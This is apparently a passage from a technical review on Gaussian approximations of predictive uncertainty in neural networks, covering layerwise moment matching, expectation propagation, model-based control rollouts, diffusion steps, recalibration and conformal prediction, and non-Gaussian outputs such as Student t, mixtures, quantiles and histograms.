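If the input to a network is uncertain, so is its output. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, estimate the output distribution by moving a Gaussian through the network one layer at a time:

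1. The layer's input is $N(\mu,\Sigma)$. Its weighted sums $Ax+b$ are then exactly Gaussian, with mean $A\mu+b$ and covariance $A\Sigma A^{\mathsf T}$.
2. The layer applies a nonlinear activation function to each sum. Kuang and Lin compute the exact mean and covariance of the result, including any residual connection, which adds a linear copy of the input to the layer's output.
3. The Gaussian with that mean and covariance becomes the input to the next layer.

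The second step needs formulas for Gaussian averages of the activation function. Take the GeLU activation, $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian $Z$ is below $x$. Let $X\sim N(\mu,\nu)$. The average of $\Phi(X)$ is the probability that $Z-X$ is at most zero. Since $Z-X$ is Gaussian with mean $-\mu$ and variance $1+\nu$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X)]=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\nu}}\right).$$

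Stein's identity says that $\mathbb{E}[(X-\mu)f(X)]=\nu\,\mathbb{E}[f'(X)]$ for a Gaussian $X$. Writing $X$ as $\mu+(X-\mu)$ and taking $f=\Phi$, whose derivative is the standard Gaussian density $\phi$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[X\Phi(X)]=\mu\,\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\nu}}\right)+\frac{\nu}{\sqrt{1+\nu}}\,\phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\nu}}\right).$$

For $\mu=0$ and $\nu=1$ the mean is 0.28, whereas applying the GeLU to the mean input would give 0.

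Kuang and Lin derive the covariances in a similar way for five activation functions. Earlier methods simplified the computation with assumptions such as a small input variance or independence between the neurons of a layer. Assuming independence can greatly understate a network's uncertainty. Suppose 100 neurons all copy the same input $X\sim N(0,1)$ and the output is their average. The output is then $X$, with standard deviation 1, but treating the neurons as independent gives 0.1.

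### How the error depends on the input variance

The usual alternative to moment matching is linearisation, which replaces the network with its tangent at the mean input. For a function $f$ and an input with mean $\mu$ and small variance $v$, linearisation approximates the output mean as $f(\mu)$. The true mean is approximately $f(\mu)+\tfrac12f''(\mu)v$, so the error is roughly proportional to $v$. For $f(x)=\sin x$, $\mu=1$ and $v=0.01$, linearisation gives 0.8415 and the true mean is 0.8373.

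Kuang and Lin prove that the error of layerwise moment matching is of order $v^2$, measured as the largest difference in the average of any test function whose first four derivatives are at most 1 in size. In a Taylor expansion of the test function, matching the mean and covariance removes the first two terms. The third term depends on how skewed the layer's output is. A smooth layer is nearly linear over a small range, so its output is nearly symmetric and the third term is of order $v^2$, like the fourth. When the variance $v$ is small, cutting it by a factor of 10 therefore cuts the linearisation error by a factor of about 10 and the moment-matching error by a factor of about 100.

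The error bound remains of order $v^2$ for any fixed number of layers, but its constant can grow with depth. Each layer can amplify the errors from earlier layers, and the bound multiplies these amplification factors together. The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero.

### Tests on random and Bayesian networks

Kuang and Lin tested the method on 36 networks, with either 5 hidden layers of 400 neurons or 20 hidden layers of 100. Some had random weights, and others had memorised ten random data points. Each network received Gaussian inputs of three different variances, and Kuang and Lin used simulation to find the true output mean and variance. They then computed the KL divergence from the best Gaussian to each method's Gaussian. This divergence is the part of the error that repeating the approximation adds.

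For the smallest input variance, layerwise moment matching beat linearisation in all 32 cases where linearisation gave a finite answer. For the largest, linearisation's median divergence was 340 times that of moment matching. The medians for two versions of the unscented transform, which passes a few chosen points through the network, were 33 and 2,000 times that of moment matching. Moment matching has a clear advantage over these alternatives, but its error bars may still be inaccurate, because the ratios only compare the methods with each other.

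In a second test, the weights were uncertain instead of the input. In a variational Bayesian network, each weight has its own Gaussian distribution, and predictions average over the weights. Kuang and Lin trained one-layer networks of this kind on eleven data sets and compared the predicted means and variances with estimates from a million random draws. Their formulas were about ten times closer in KL divergence than a leading series approximation. The formulas were not exact even with one hidden layer, because the product of a random weight and a random activation is not Gaussian.

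Kuang and Lin trained these networks by sampling because training with a faulty propagation formula can adjust the weight variances to compensate for the error. For example, if the formula gives a variance of $2a$ for $aZ$, whose true variance is $a^2$, training would set $a$ so that $2a$ fits the data. Good test scores from a network trained with the formula are therefore weak evidence that its propagation is accurate.

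The method is fairly fast. On a wide network it took 88 milliseconds, while simulating 65,536 inputs took 1.8 seconds. It does not yet handle softmax, the function used in the attention layers of language models.

### A constant output with reported spread

Kuang and Lin also built a network on which their method fails. Its first neuron outputs 2 if the input $X\sim N(0,1)$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Its second neuron outputs $\alpha$ if the first neuron's output exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The first neuron's output never exceeds 2, so the network always outputs 0.

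The first neuron's output has mean 1 and variance 1, so the method passes on $N(1,1)$, which has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 3. For $\alpha=100$, the method gives an output with mean 2.3 and standard deviation 14.9, and both numbers grow without limit as $\alpha$ increases. Repeated replacement gives too much uncertainty here and gave far too little in the squaring example, so a user can't correct the error by always widening or always narrowing the result.

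The counterexample has one neuron per layer. In a wide network, each neuron's input is a weighted sum of many activations, and such sums are often close to Gaussian. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use this for plain feedforward networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They also carry forward higher cumulants, which describe some of the shape that a Gaussian discards. A distribution's first cumulant is its mean, its second is its covariance, and its third and higher cumulants are zero if it is Gaussian.

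For $L$ hidden layers of width $n$, Wu and colleagues conjecture that tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a mean squared error of at most order $(L/n)^K$, relative to the output's variance. The error would then grow with depth and shrink with width. Each extra order would multiply the error by about $L/n$, but it also multiplies the computation by about $n$. In networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the method beat random sampling over a wide range of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It did especially well on rare events, whose probabilities a plain Gaussian can get badly wrong. The theory covers random weights, but training may make a network rely on a few neurons whose inputs are far from Gaussian.

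### Learning from one observation at a time

Bayesian inference also often uses repeated Gaussian approximation. It starts with a prior distribution for an unknown quantity and multiplies it by one factor for each observation. The product, rescaled to have total probability one, is the posterior, which is usually not Gaussian even when the prior is.

Assumed density filtering multiplies the current Gaussian by one factor, replaces the result with its moment-matched Gaussian, and moves on to the next observation. Each replacement is the best Gaussian approximation in forward KL, but only to the distribution the filter has at that step.

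Suppose the prior for $\theta$ is $N(0,1)$ and a sensor reports that $\theta$ is positive. The exact posterior is the right half of the bell curve, and the filter replaces it with $N(0.80,\,0.36)$, which still gives negative values a probability of 9%. If a second sensor then reports the same fact, the exact posterior stays the same. The filter, however, cuts off the remaining 9% and moves to $N(0.91,\,0.26)$, so it counts the same information almost twice.

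Hjort and Titterington (2010) point out in *On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems* that the result can also depend on the order of the observations. They nevertheless found that repeating the approximation does little harm when estimating $\mu$ from observations that each come from $N(-\mu,1)$ or $N(\mu,1)$ with equal probability. After many observations, the filter's variance agrees with the correct one. Each replacement is then nearly exact, because the current Gaussian is so narrow that the next factor barely changes its shape.

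Variational Bayes, which minimises reverse KL, is too confident in the same problem. It adds one unit of precision (the inverse of the variance) per observation, as though we knew which of the two Gaussians each outcome came from. For $\mu=0.5$ the correct amount is about 0.34, so its 90% interval would cover only about two thirds of the probability. Hjort and Titterington's argument is not fully rigorous, and it describes a filter that has settled near one answer, although these data can never distinguish $\mu$ from $-\mu$. They also report another example in which the forward-KL method fails.

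### Expectation propagation

Expectation propagation tries to repair the order dependence by going back over the factors. It keeps a separate Gaussian stand-in for each one, and updates a stand-in as follows:

1. Divide the current approximation by the factor's old stand-in. The quotient, the cavity distribution, contains the information from all the other factors.
2. Multiply the cavity by the true factor and match moments.
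3. Divide the new Gaussian by the cavity to get the new stand-in.

The algorithm repeats this for every factor until the approximation stops changing. It aims for the Gaussian that matches the moments of the exact posterior, but each update minimises a KL divergence for a single factor. Cunningham and colleagues note that these local divergences have no obvious relation to the global one, so only testing can show how good the approximation is.

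Cunningham and colleagues tested expectation propagation on the probability that a Gaussian vector lands in a given region, which slower numerical integration can compute nearly exactly. For rectangular regions, where each factor is a pair of limits on one coordinate, they drew 1,000 random problems in each of several dimensions from 2 to 100. The median relative error in the logarithm of the probability was around 0.01%, and errors rarely exceeded 1%. Expectation propagation was also 10 to 1,000 times faster than numerical integration in their examples.

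For regions with slanted sides, the typical error was 10 to 100 times larger, and it grew with the number of sides. To explain this, the researchers took a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and the square from −1 to 1 in each direction, which has a probability of 47%. They found two sources of error:

- Repeating the same limits up to 1,000 times leaves the square unchanged, but expectation propagation then underestimates its probability by an ever larger factor. This is the double counting from the sensor example.
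- Describing the square as the overlap of two larger boxes makes expectation propagation overestimate the probability. Each Gaussian stand-in includes some probability that lies inside one box but outside the other.

Removing redundant limits fixes these two cases, but not the general problem. A stack of squares, each rotated very slightly from the last, has no redundant limits and still gives large errors. More computation doesn't help either, because the algorithm has already converged to a wrong answer.

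The division in the third step also causes a problem when the new Gaussian is wider than the cavity, because the quotient then has a negative variance. Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, avoid the division by computing the message from a factor to a variable and matching its moments directly. This message is the function that the factor and its other variables contribute to that variable's distribution.

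If a weight $x$ and an activation $y$ are independent Gaussians, their product has mean $\mu_x\mu_y$ and variance $(\mu_x^2+\sigma_x^2)(\mu_y^2+\sigma_y^2)-\mu_x^2\mu_y^2$. For $N(2,1)$ and $N(3,1)$, the forward message is therefore $N(6,14)$. The message no longer depends on what the rest of the model implies about the product, so each training example needs only one forward and one backward pass.

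The combined distribution no longer has matched moments, because multiplying two Gaussians is not the same as matching the moments of the exact product. Herbrich and colleagues prove that the KL error in a variable's distribution is at most a constant times the KL error of the message. The theorem requires the message to have a finite total area, so it doesn't cover the message for "$\theta$ is positive", which gives every positive value the same weight. The message from a product back to one of its inputs fails the same condition, and they handle it separately.

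They tested the method on small Bayesian neural networks. On a one-dimensional curve, its median NLL outside the training range was 0.80, compared with 4.05 for an ordinary network trained with AdamW. Their theorem covers one message at a time, and they describe the error that builds up over repeated passes as the most pressing open problem. That error matters most for the reliability of a deep network's error bars.

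### Forecasting many steps ahead

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a model of how a system responds to actions, then uses it to plan. The program forecasts several steps ahead by feeding each predicted state back into the model, a process called a rollout.

PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced in 2011, uses a Gaussian process as its model of the dynamics. If the current state is Gaussian and the kernel is suitable, the mean and covariance of the next state have exact formulas. PILCO replaces the next state's distribution with the Gaussian that has those moments, and repeats this at each step up to the planning horizon. It then computes the expected cost and adjusts the controller to lower it. PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pole on a cart from less than half a minute of experience.

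The Gaussian can be badly wrong when the system has two distinct likely outcomes. Suppose a balanced pole falls left or right with equal probability, ending near −1 or 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The matched Gaussian is $N(0,\,1.01)$, whose peak is at the upright position. Let the reward be $\exp(-x^2/(2\cdot0.25^2))$, which is 1 for an upright pole and nearly 0 for a fallen one. The true expected reward is 0.001, but the Gaussian gives 0.24.

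This error can still help the planner. If a slightly better controller ends at ±0.9, the true reward rises only to 0.003, which gives the planner almost no signal of improvement. Under the Gaussian, the reward rises from 0.24 to 0.27. In 2016, Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen replaced the Gaussian process with a Bayesian neural network and the exact formulas with simulated particles. They still refitted a single Gaussian to the particles at every step, arguing that a one-peak fit smooths the objective and penalises controllers that let the state split into two groups.

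Parmas and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2018. They found that gradients computed through long simulated rollouts can become enormous and essentially random in direction, because small early changes have chaotic effects later. With a more robust gradient estimator, their particle method matched PILCO without any Gaussian replacement. This suggests that the replacement had helped mainly by making the optimisation easier, rather than by making the forecasts more accurate.

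Chua and colleagues (2018) used neural networks to model simulated control tasks and compared moment matching with several ways of propagating particles. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of propagation method. Ensembles of networks with Gaussian outputs did best, then single networks with Gaussian outputs, then ensembles without a learned variance. Their planner tries many action sequences and needs no gradients, so a smoother objective would probably have helped less than it did in PILCO.

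Predictive uncertainty can also be wrong when every distribution is exactly Gaussian, if the method ignores correlation between time steps. Suppose a vehicle drifts by the same unknown amount $a\sim N(0,1)$ at every step. After 10 steps its position is $10a$, with a standard deviation of 10. A method that carries forward only the distribution of the current position treats the drift as independent at each step, so it adds ten variances of 1 and gets a standard deviation of 3.2. Its 90% interval covers only about 40% of outcomes. Gal and colleagues criticised PILCO for ignoring this correlation. Some of Chua and colleagues' particle methods can preserve it by keeping each particle with the same ensemble member for the whole rollout.

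Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2025) use moment matching instead of random sampling to pass an uncertain next state through the network that estimates future reward. They report that removing the sampling noise speeds up learning from fixed data sets. Their method treats the neurons of a layer as independent, so it can miss correlations, as in the example with 100 copies.

### Denoising in small steps

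Diffusion models generate images with a long chain of Gaussian steps, which together can produce very complicated distributions. The training process adds a little Gaussian noise to an image many times, until only noise remains. The model learns to reverse this process. Given the noisy image $x_n$, it predicts a Gaussian for the slightly less noisy image $x_{n-1}$, samples from that Gaussian, and repeats the step starting from the sample.

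PILCO replaces the distribution over all possible states with a Gaussian, while a diffusion model uses a Gaussian only for the next image given the current one. Different samples from a diffusion model can follow different paths, so its final distribution can have many peaks.

When each noising step depends only on the image before it, the KL divergence between the true and modeled distributions over image sequences equals the divergence between their starting distributions plus the sum of the average divergences at each step. The divergence for the final image alone cannot exceed this total.

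The Gaussian approximation can be nearly exact for a small step, as the two-peaked mixture from earlier sections shows. Let $x$ come from $N(-3,1)$ or $N(3,1)$ with equal probability, and let $y$ be $x$ plus Gaussian noise. It is hardest to tell which peak $x$ came from when $y=0$. Given $y=0$, $x$ again follows an equal mixture of two Gaussians, but the distance between them depends on the noise variance.

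| Standard deviation of the noise | Distance between the two parts, in their standard deviations | Loss of the best Gaussian at $y=0$ (nats) | Variance of $x$ at $y=0$ | Variance of $x$ at $y=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.000004 | 0.0108 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 0.20 | 2.75 | 0.50 |

With little noise, $x$ must be close to $y$, and the mixture's density is smooth and nearly linear over such a short range, so the distribution of $x$ given $y$ has a single narrow peak. If we split noise of standard deviation 1 into 100 equal steps, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best Gaussian's KL error is less than 0.00004 nats at any step and any value of $y$, so the total error over the chain is less than 0.004 nats.

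The last two columns show why the variance matters more when there are few steps. With small steps, the best variance is nearly the same everywhere, so one fixed value per step is good enough. With the large step, the best variance is 5.5 times higher between the peaks than at one of them.

Generating an image with hundreds of steps is slow, so users often skip most of them. Bao and colleagues therefore let the variance depend on the current image and on the pixel. They show that the best variance is a known constant plus a term proportional to the variance of the added noise given the noisy image. One network already predicts the average noise. A second can predict the average squared noise, and subtracting the square of the average noise gives the noise variance.

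Their corrected version instead predicts the squared error of the first network's noise estimate, which also widens the Gaussian to allow for errors in its mean. With almost the same amount of computation, it gave better likelihoods than earlier choices of covariance and improved the images in most cases, especially with few steps. They kept the covariance diagonal because sampling with a full covariance matrix is slow.

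Even with the best variance, a Gaussian can't match a distribution with two peaks. In the example with noise of standard deviation 1, 24% of samples from the best Gaussian at $y=0$ fall between −0.5 and 0.5, compared with 8% of samples from the true distribution. Taking smaller steps removes most of this error but requires running the network more times.

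## What can correct or replace a Gaussian output, and how well does it work?

Some repairs adjust a trained model's forecasts using held-out data, and others replace the Gaussian with a more flexible output and retrain the model. As an example of the first kind, suppose waiting times are exponential with mean 1, and an overfitted network predicts the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. The table shows its 90% interval before and after three adjustments, assuming plenty of held-out data.

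| Forecast | 90% interval | Coverage | Outcomes below | Outcomes above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian as trained | 0.18 to 1.82 | 68% | 16% | 16% |
| Variance rescaling | −0.64 to 2.64 | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| Conformal prediction, symmetric | −0.30 to 2.30 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Quantile recalibration | 0.05 to 3.00 | 90% | 5% | 5% |

### Rescaling the variance

The simplest repair, described in Section 5, multiplies every predicted variance by one factor. Here the squared errors average four times the predicted variance, so the factor is four and the predicted standard deviation doubles. For models with several outputs, *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) describes fitting a separate factor for each output.

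Rescaling corrects the size of the error bars but leaves the shape Gaussian. In the example, every miss is now on the high side, and the 99% interval covers only 97% of outcomes. A single scaling factor also can't fix variances that are too small at some inputs and too large at others. Isotonic regression, which fits an increasing step function, can correct this if the errors depend on the predicted variance. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) points out that all inputs on the same step then get the same variance, so they can no longer be ranked by uncertainty.

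Heavy tails make even a single factor hard to estimate, because a few extreme errors dominate the average of the squares. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, simulated data sets of 5,000 errors whose stated variances were correct. A standard test of whether the squared errors match the variances should have accepted 95% of these data sets, but it accepted 65% when the errors followed a Student t distribution with 2.1 degrees of freedom.

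In *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (2024), Pernot then examined 33 data sets of material properties whose error bars had already been rescaled in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024). Intervals of one standard deviation contained too many outcomes in all 33. At the 95% level, 10 data sets had tails too heavy to test. Of the other 23, 18 passed, and the remaining five covered no more than 97% of outcomes.

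The errors, divided by their stated standard deviations, mostly followed Student t distributions. Pernot shows that the Gaussian 95% interval covers between 94.5% and 95.5% of such errors when the distribution has more than 3 degrees of freedom. This is the crossing point from section 4, so many rescaled models would pass a check at 95% even though their 50% and 99.9% intervals are wrong.

### Quantile recalibration

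Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, proposed a repair that corrects every level at once:

1. For each held-out case, compute the PIT value, the probability the forecast gave to values no larger than the outcome.
2. For each level $p$, count the share $R(p)$ of PIT values that are at most $p$.
3. Replace each new forecast's cumulative probability $F(y)$ with $R(F(y))$.

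If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below their forecasts' 95% quantiles, the method relabels those as 80% quantiles. In the waiting-time example, after rescaling, 92.9% of outcomes fall below the Gaussian's 95% quantile. The method uses the Gaussian's 97.7% quantile (3.00) as the true 95% quantile and its 17.1% quantile (0.05) as the true 5% quantile.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight small data sets. They measured calibration error as the sum of squared gaps between stated and observed probabilities. Recalibration lowered the error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight data sets, for example from 0.205 to 0.017 on one about cars. It slightly raised the error of Bayesian linear regression on two.

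The method uses the same relabelling at every input, so it fully corrects the shape of the error distribution only if all inputs share that shape. Suppose half the inputs have exponential errors that skew upwards and the other half have the mirror image of those errors. The pooled errors are symmetric, and the recalibrated 90% interval extends 1.30 standard deviations on each side. It covers exactly 90% of outcomes in both groups, but at the inputs with upward skew, 10% of outcomes lie above the interval and none below, whereas the forecast assigns 5% to each side.

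Forecasts can also pass the calibration test even when their variances don't indicate which inputs are uncertain. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) criticised the definition used by Kuleshov and colleagues for this reason and proposed comparing squared errors with predicted variances instead.

Recalibration can also raise the NLL. It multiplies the forecast density by the slope of $R$, and if $R$ interpolates linearly between held-out PIT values, that slope jumps at each one. For a forecast that was already perfect, this adds about 0.42 nats to the NLL on new data, however large the held-out set, because new outcomes tend to land in the wide gaps between PIT values, where the slope is too low. Dheur and Ben Taieb found that linear interpolation significantly raised the NLL in their study of 57 data sets, and that a smoothed version of $R$ largely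 avoided this.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds for any number of held-out cases. A common version uses the size of the error, in predicted standard deviations, as a score:

1. Compute the score $|y-\mu(x)|/\sigma(x)$ for each of $n$ held-out cases.
2. For coverage $c$, take the score $\hat q$ with rank $\lceil (n+1)c\rceil$, counting from the smallest and rounding up.
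3. For a new input, report the interval $\mu(x)\pm\hat q\,\sigma(x)$.

With 99 held-out cases and 90% coverage, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it is at most $\hat q$ with probability 90/100. This holds whatever the shape of the errors or the quality of the network, although a poor network will produce wide intervals.

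The guarantee is an average over both possible held-out sets and inputs. With 99 held-out cases, the true coverage varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Under the rule, a 99.9% interval needs at least 999 held-out cases to be finite.

In the waiting-time example, the symmetric score gives exactly 90% coverage, with every miss above the interval. Using PIT values as scores and conformalising each end separately gives the interval 0.05 to 3.00, the same as quantile recalibration. Dheur and Ben Taieb prove that quantile recalibration is conformal prediction with PIT values as scores, provided that step 2 of recalibration divides the count by $n+1$ instead of $n$.

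Coverage can still be wrong at individual inputs. Suppose half the inputs have exponential errors with standard deviation 1 and half with standard deviation 3, but the network predicts the same standard deviation everywhere. A conformal interval with 90% average coverage then covers 98% of outcomes at the inputs with smaller errors and 82% at the others. A network that had learned the two variances would give 90% coverage at both, so a good variance estimate is still useful. The guarantee of average coverage fails if new cases come from a different source, such as a hospital with different patients.

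Exact coverage at every input is unattainable, but users can check coverage within groups. Pernot split each of the 18 data sets that passed at 95% into 20 groups by predicted uncertainty. The test rejected few or no groups in most data sets, and four in the worst.

Dheur and Ben Taieb compared these post-hoc methods with penalties that push a network towards calibration during training. They tested both on networks that predict either a mixture of three Gaussians or 64 quantiles. The post-hoc methods gave significantly better calibration. The penalties usually gave a better CRPS (section 5), partly because the researchers rejected penalty strengths that raised the CRPS by more than 10%. For the quantile networks, conformal prediction did best on both calibration and CRPS. Combining a penalty with a post-hoc method did not significantly improve calibration and worsened the other scores.

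### Student t outputs

An output that can take other shapes at each input can fix errors that no adjustment common to all inputs can reach. The simplest such change is to a Student t distribution. The network predicts a location $\mu$, a scale $\sigma$ and the degrees of freedom $\nu$, and trains on the t distribution's own NLL. For an error $r=y-\mu$, the part of the loss that depends on $r$ is

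$$\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{r^2}{\nu\sigma^2}\right).$$

For a Student-t output, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the location is $(\nu+1)\,r/(\nu\sigma^2+r^2)$, where $r$ is the error. With $\nu=3$ and $\sigma=1$, the derivative is 1 for an error of 1 and 0.39 for an error of 10. For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the corresponding values are 1 and 10. Outliers therefore distort the t network much less.

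Replacing the Gaussian with a t distribution gives up moment matching, so when the errors are skewed, the best location is no longer the mean. For exponential outcomes it lies below the mean, because the loss gives less weight to outcomes far out in the long upper tail. The t distribution is also symmetric, so it can't represent the skew.

*Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) compared the options on small networks with the same training settings. One data set contained performance scores between 10 and 100 for 10,000 students. The table shows results for the smallest and largest networks.

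| Network | Output | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 8 neurons | Gaussian | 90.4% | 198.4 | 0.76 |
| 1 layer of 8 neurons | Student t | 90.0% | 6.8 | 1.39 |
| 1 layer of 8 neurons | Two quantiles | 89.9% | 10.6 | 1.26 |
| 3 layers of 32 neurons | Gaussian | 89.6% | 9.0 | 2.00 |
| 3 layers of 32 neurons | Student t | 92.7% | 7.0 | 2.71 |
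| 3 layers of 32 neurons | Two quantiles | 90.0% | 7.5 | 3.51 |

The Gaussian's shape cannot explain a width of 198. Scores between 10 and 100 have a standard deviation of at most 45, so a single Gaussian that ignored the inputs and used the overall mean and variance would have 90% intervals no wider than 148. The small Gaussian networks evidently failed to train under these settings. The t networks trained more reliably, which is a practical advantage, but the table gives little evidence about what a well-trained Gaussian network would lose.

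In an experiment on artificial data, Pourkamali-Anaraki added outliers to 10% of the points on a noisy line. The 90% intervals from the Gaussian and Student's t networks both covered 95% of test outcomes, but the t intervals were 18% narrower.

### Mixture density networks

A mixture density network predicts the weights, means and variances of $K$ Gaussians and trains on the NLL of their weighted sum:

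$$-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k(x)\,N\big(y;\mu_k(x),\sigma_k^2(x)\big).$$

With enough components, a mixture can approximate skewed, heavy-tailed and many-peaked distributions. Its mean, variance and CRPS have exact formulas, but its quantiles must be computed numerically, and Bahl and colleagues note that finding its most likely value also takes a numerical search. Training is less stable than for one Gaussian, because a single component can shrink its variance toward zero around one outcome and lower the loss without limit while the other components cover the remaining outcomes.

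In *GGMPs*, Tekriwal, Risser and colleagues (2026) tested mixture density networks on data with many observations per input, so they could see the true shape of the outcome distribution at each input. The additive-manufacturing data have 600,000 measurements from 24 process settings. The temperature data come from about 7,000 US weather stations. The log score here is the average log density at the outcome, so higher is better.

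| Data | Components | Log score | 50% interval covers | 90% interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 1 | −0.94 | 51% | 91% |
| Artificial | 10 | −0.35 | 67% | 98% |
| Temperature | 1 | −3.76 | 42% | 60% |
| Temperature | 10 | −3.67 | 50% | 89% |
| Additive manufacturing | 1 | −6.47 | 71% | 98% |
| Additive manufacturing | 10 | −5.50 | 59% | 97% |

A ten-component mixture improved the log score on all three data sets, by almost one nat on the manufacturing data. It also reduced the 50% interval's coverage on that data from 71% to 59%, so the interval was still too wide. On the artificial data, the mixture gained 0.6 nats but its coverage got worse, so neither measure can replace the other.

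The temperature result overstates what the extra components achieved. If a Gaussian network's squared errors averaged no more than its predicted variances, in the sense of section 5, Chebyshev's inequality would guarantee at least 74% coverage for its 95% interval. The one-component network covered 66%, so its variances were too small on the held-out stations, and rescaling them might have recovered part of the gap.

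The manufacturing gain is also fragile. With 25 components, the log score fell to −6.43, barely better than a single Gaussian's. The test used about a fifth of the 24 settings, so one or two unusual ones could change the ranking.

### Quantile and histogram outputs

A quantile network predicts a few quantiles without assuming a family of distributions. For the quantile at level $\tau$, it minimizes the pinball loss, which is the distance between the outcome and the prediction $q$, multiplied by $\tau$ when the outcome is above $q$ and by $1-\tau$ when it is below. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to $q$ is $P(Y<q)-\tau$, so the expected loss is smallest when a share $\tau$ of outcomes falls below $q$. Summing the loss over many levels approximates the CRPS.

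Pinball loss doesn't divide by a variance, so it avoids the exploding gradients of the NLL, but overfitting can still make a quantile network's intervals too narrow. In Pourkamali-Anaraki's test on the energy needs of buildings, the median coverage of the quantile networks' 90% intervals fell from 89.9% to 84.7% as the hidden layer grew from 8 to 32 neurons. Separately predicted quantiles can also cross, for example when the predicted 80% quantile is above the predicted 90% quantile.

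A histogram network divides the range of outcomes into bins and predicts a probability for each, and it is trained with the same cross-entropy loss as a classifier. TabPFN, which makes predictions for new tables of data without further training, uses this kind of output. The approximation improves quickly as the bins shrink. For exponential waiting times with mean 1, bins of width 0.5 give a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats, compared with 0.42 for the best Gaussian.

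Histograms need more data than Gaussians because cross-entropy treats nearby and distant bins as equally wrong, so the loss does not encourage smoothness. As a rule of thumb, estimating $k$ free numbers from $n$ observations adds about $k/(2n)$ nats to the log loss on new data. A 50-bin histogram has 49 free numbers and a Gaussian has two, so estimation error adds about $47/(2n)$ nats more for the histogram. If the noise is logistic, the best Gaussian's log loss is only 0.014 nats above the minimum, and the histogram does better only after about 1,700 observations at a single input. A network that shares information between similar inputs needs fewer observations at each.

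| Output | Loss | Numbers to predict | Exact formulas | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian NLL | 2 | Almost everything | One symmetric shape |
| Student t | Student t NLL | 3 | Mean and variance, where finite | Symmetric, one peak |
| Mixture of $K$ Gaussians | Mixture NLL | $3K$ | Mean, variance, CRPS | Unstable training |
| Quantiles | Pinball loss | One per level | The chosen quantiles | No information beyond the outermost levels |
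| Histogram | Cross-entropy | One per bin | Sums over bins | Needs more data and a fixed range |

### What forecasting models use now

Time-series foundation models train on many series and then forecast new ones without further training. Most do not output a single Gaussian. According to *This Time is Different* (2025), Lag-Llama predicts a Student t distribution, and Moirai predicts a mixture of Gaussian, Student t, log-normal and negative-binomial distributions. The same paper introduced Toto, which used a mixture of Student t distributions and forecast better with it than with a single Student t.

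*Toto 2.0* (2026) then dropped the mixture because it became numerically unstable in larger models. The new version predicts nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and sorts them so they can't cross. The paper describes quantile outputs as standard among leading models. The widest interval these quantiles give is 80%, so a user who needs a 99% interval has to estimate the tails another way. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) describes Sundial, which learns to turn Gaussian noise into forecast samples. The samples can follow almost any distribution, but the user has to draw many of them to estimate an interval.

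*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) trained four kinds of output on the internal values of several pretrained forecasting models. Quantile, Student t and mixture outputs had almost the same calibration error on every data set. Gaussian outputs were significantly worse and consistently underconfident, meaning their intervals were too wide. This fits the pattern from section 4 for heavy-tailed outcomes. Since all the outputs used the same internal values, the result is better evidence against the Gaussian's shape than a comparison of separately trained networks would be.

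Financial returns often have heavy tails. *Heads, Not Backbones* (2026) compared single-number, Gaussian and Gaussian-mixture outputs for returns on four network designs, and concluded that the choice of output mattered more than the design.

### When a Gaussian is still the better choice

Gaussians are unusually easy to combine. Suppose a model forecasts a temperature as $N(20,4)$ and a sensor with Gaussian noise of variance 1 reads 23. The updated forecast is also Gaussian, with precision (inverse variance) $\tfrac14+1=1.25$, so its variance is 0.8 and its mean is $(20/4+23)/1.25=22.4$. The Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking moving objects, repeats this update at every step. If the system is linear, the noise is uncorrelated over time, and the filter uses the right noise means and variances, it gives the best linear estimate and the correct average squared error of that estimate,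 even if the noise is not Gaussian.

Mixtures lack this convenience. Tekriwal and colleagues note that a model with $K$ possible components at each of $N$ inputs has a joint likelihood with $K^N$ terms, which is about 282 billion for three components and 24 inputs. They avoid this problem by fitting a separate Gaussian process to each component, which assumes we know which components correspond across inputs.

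Some decisions depend only on the mean and variance, which the matched Gaussian preserves. A power company faces such a decision if its cost grows with the square of the gap between scheduled and actual demand. A Student t output can be worse here. Pourkamali-Anaraki's networks can predict any number of degrees of freedom above 1, but the variance is infinite at 2 or below, which makes the expected cost infinite too.

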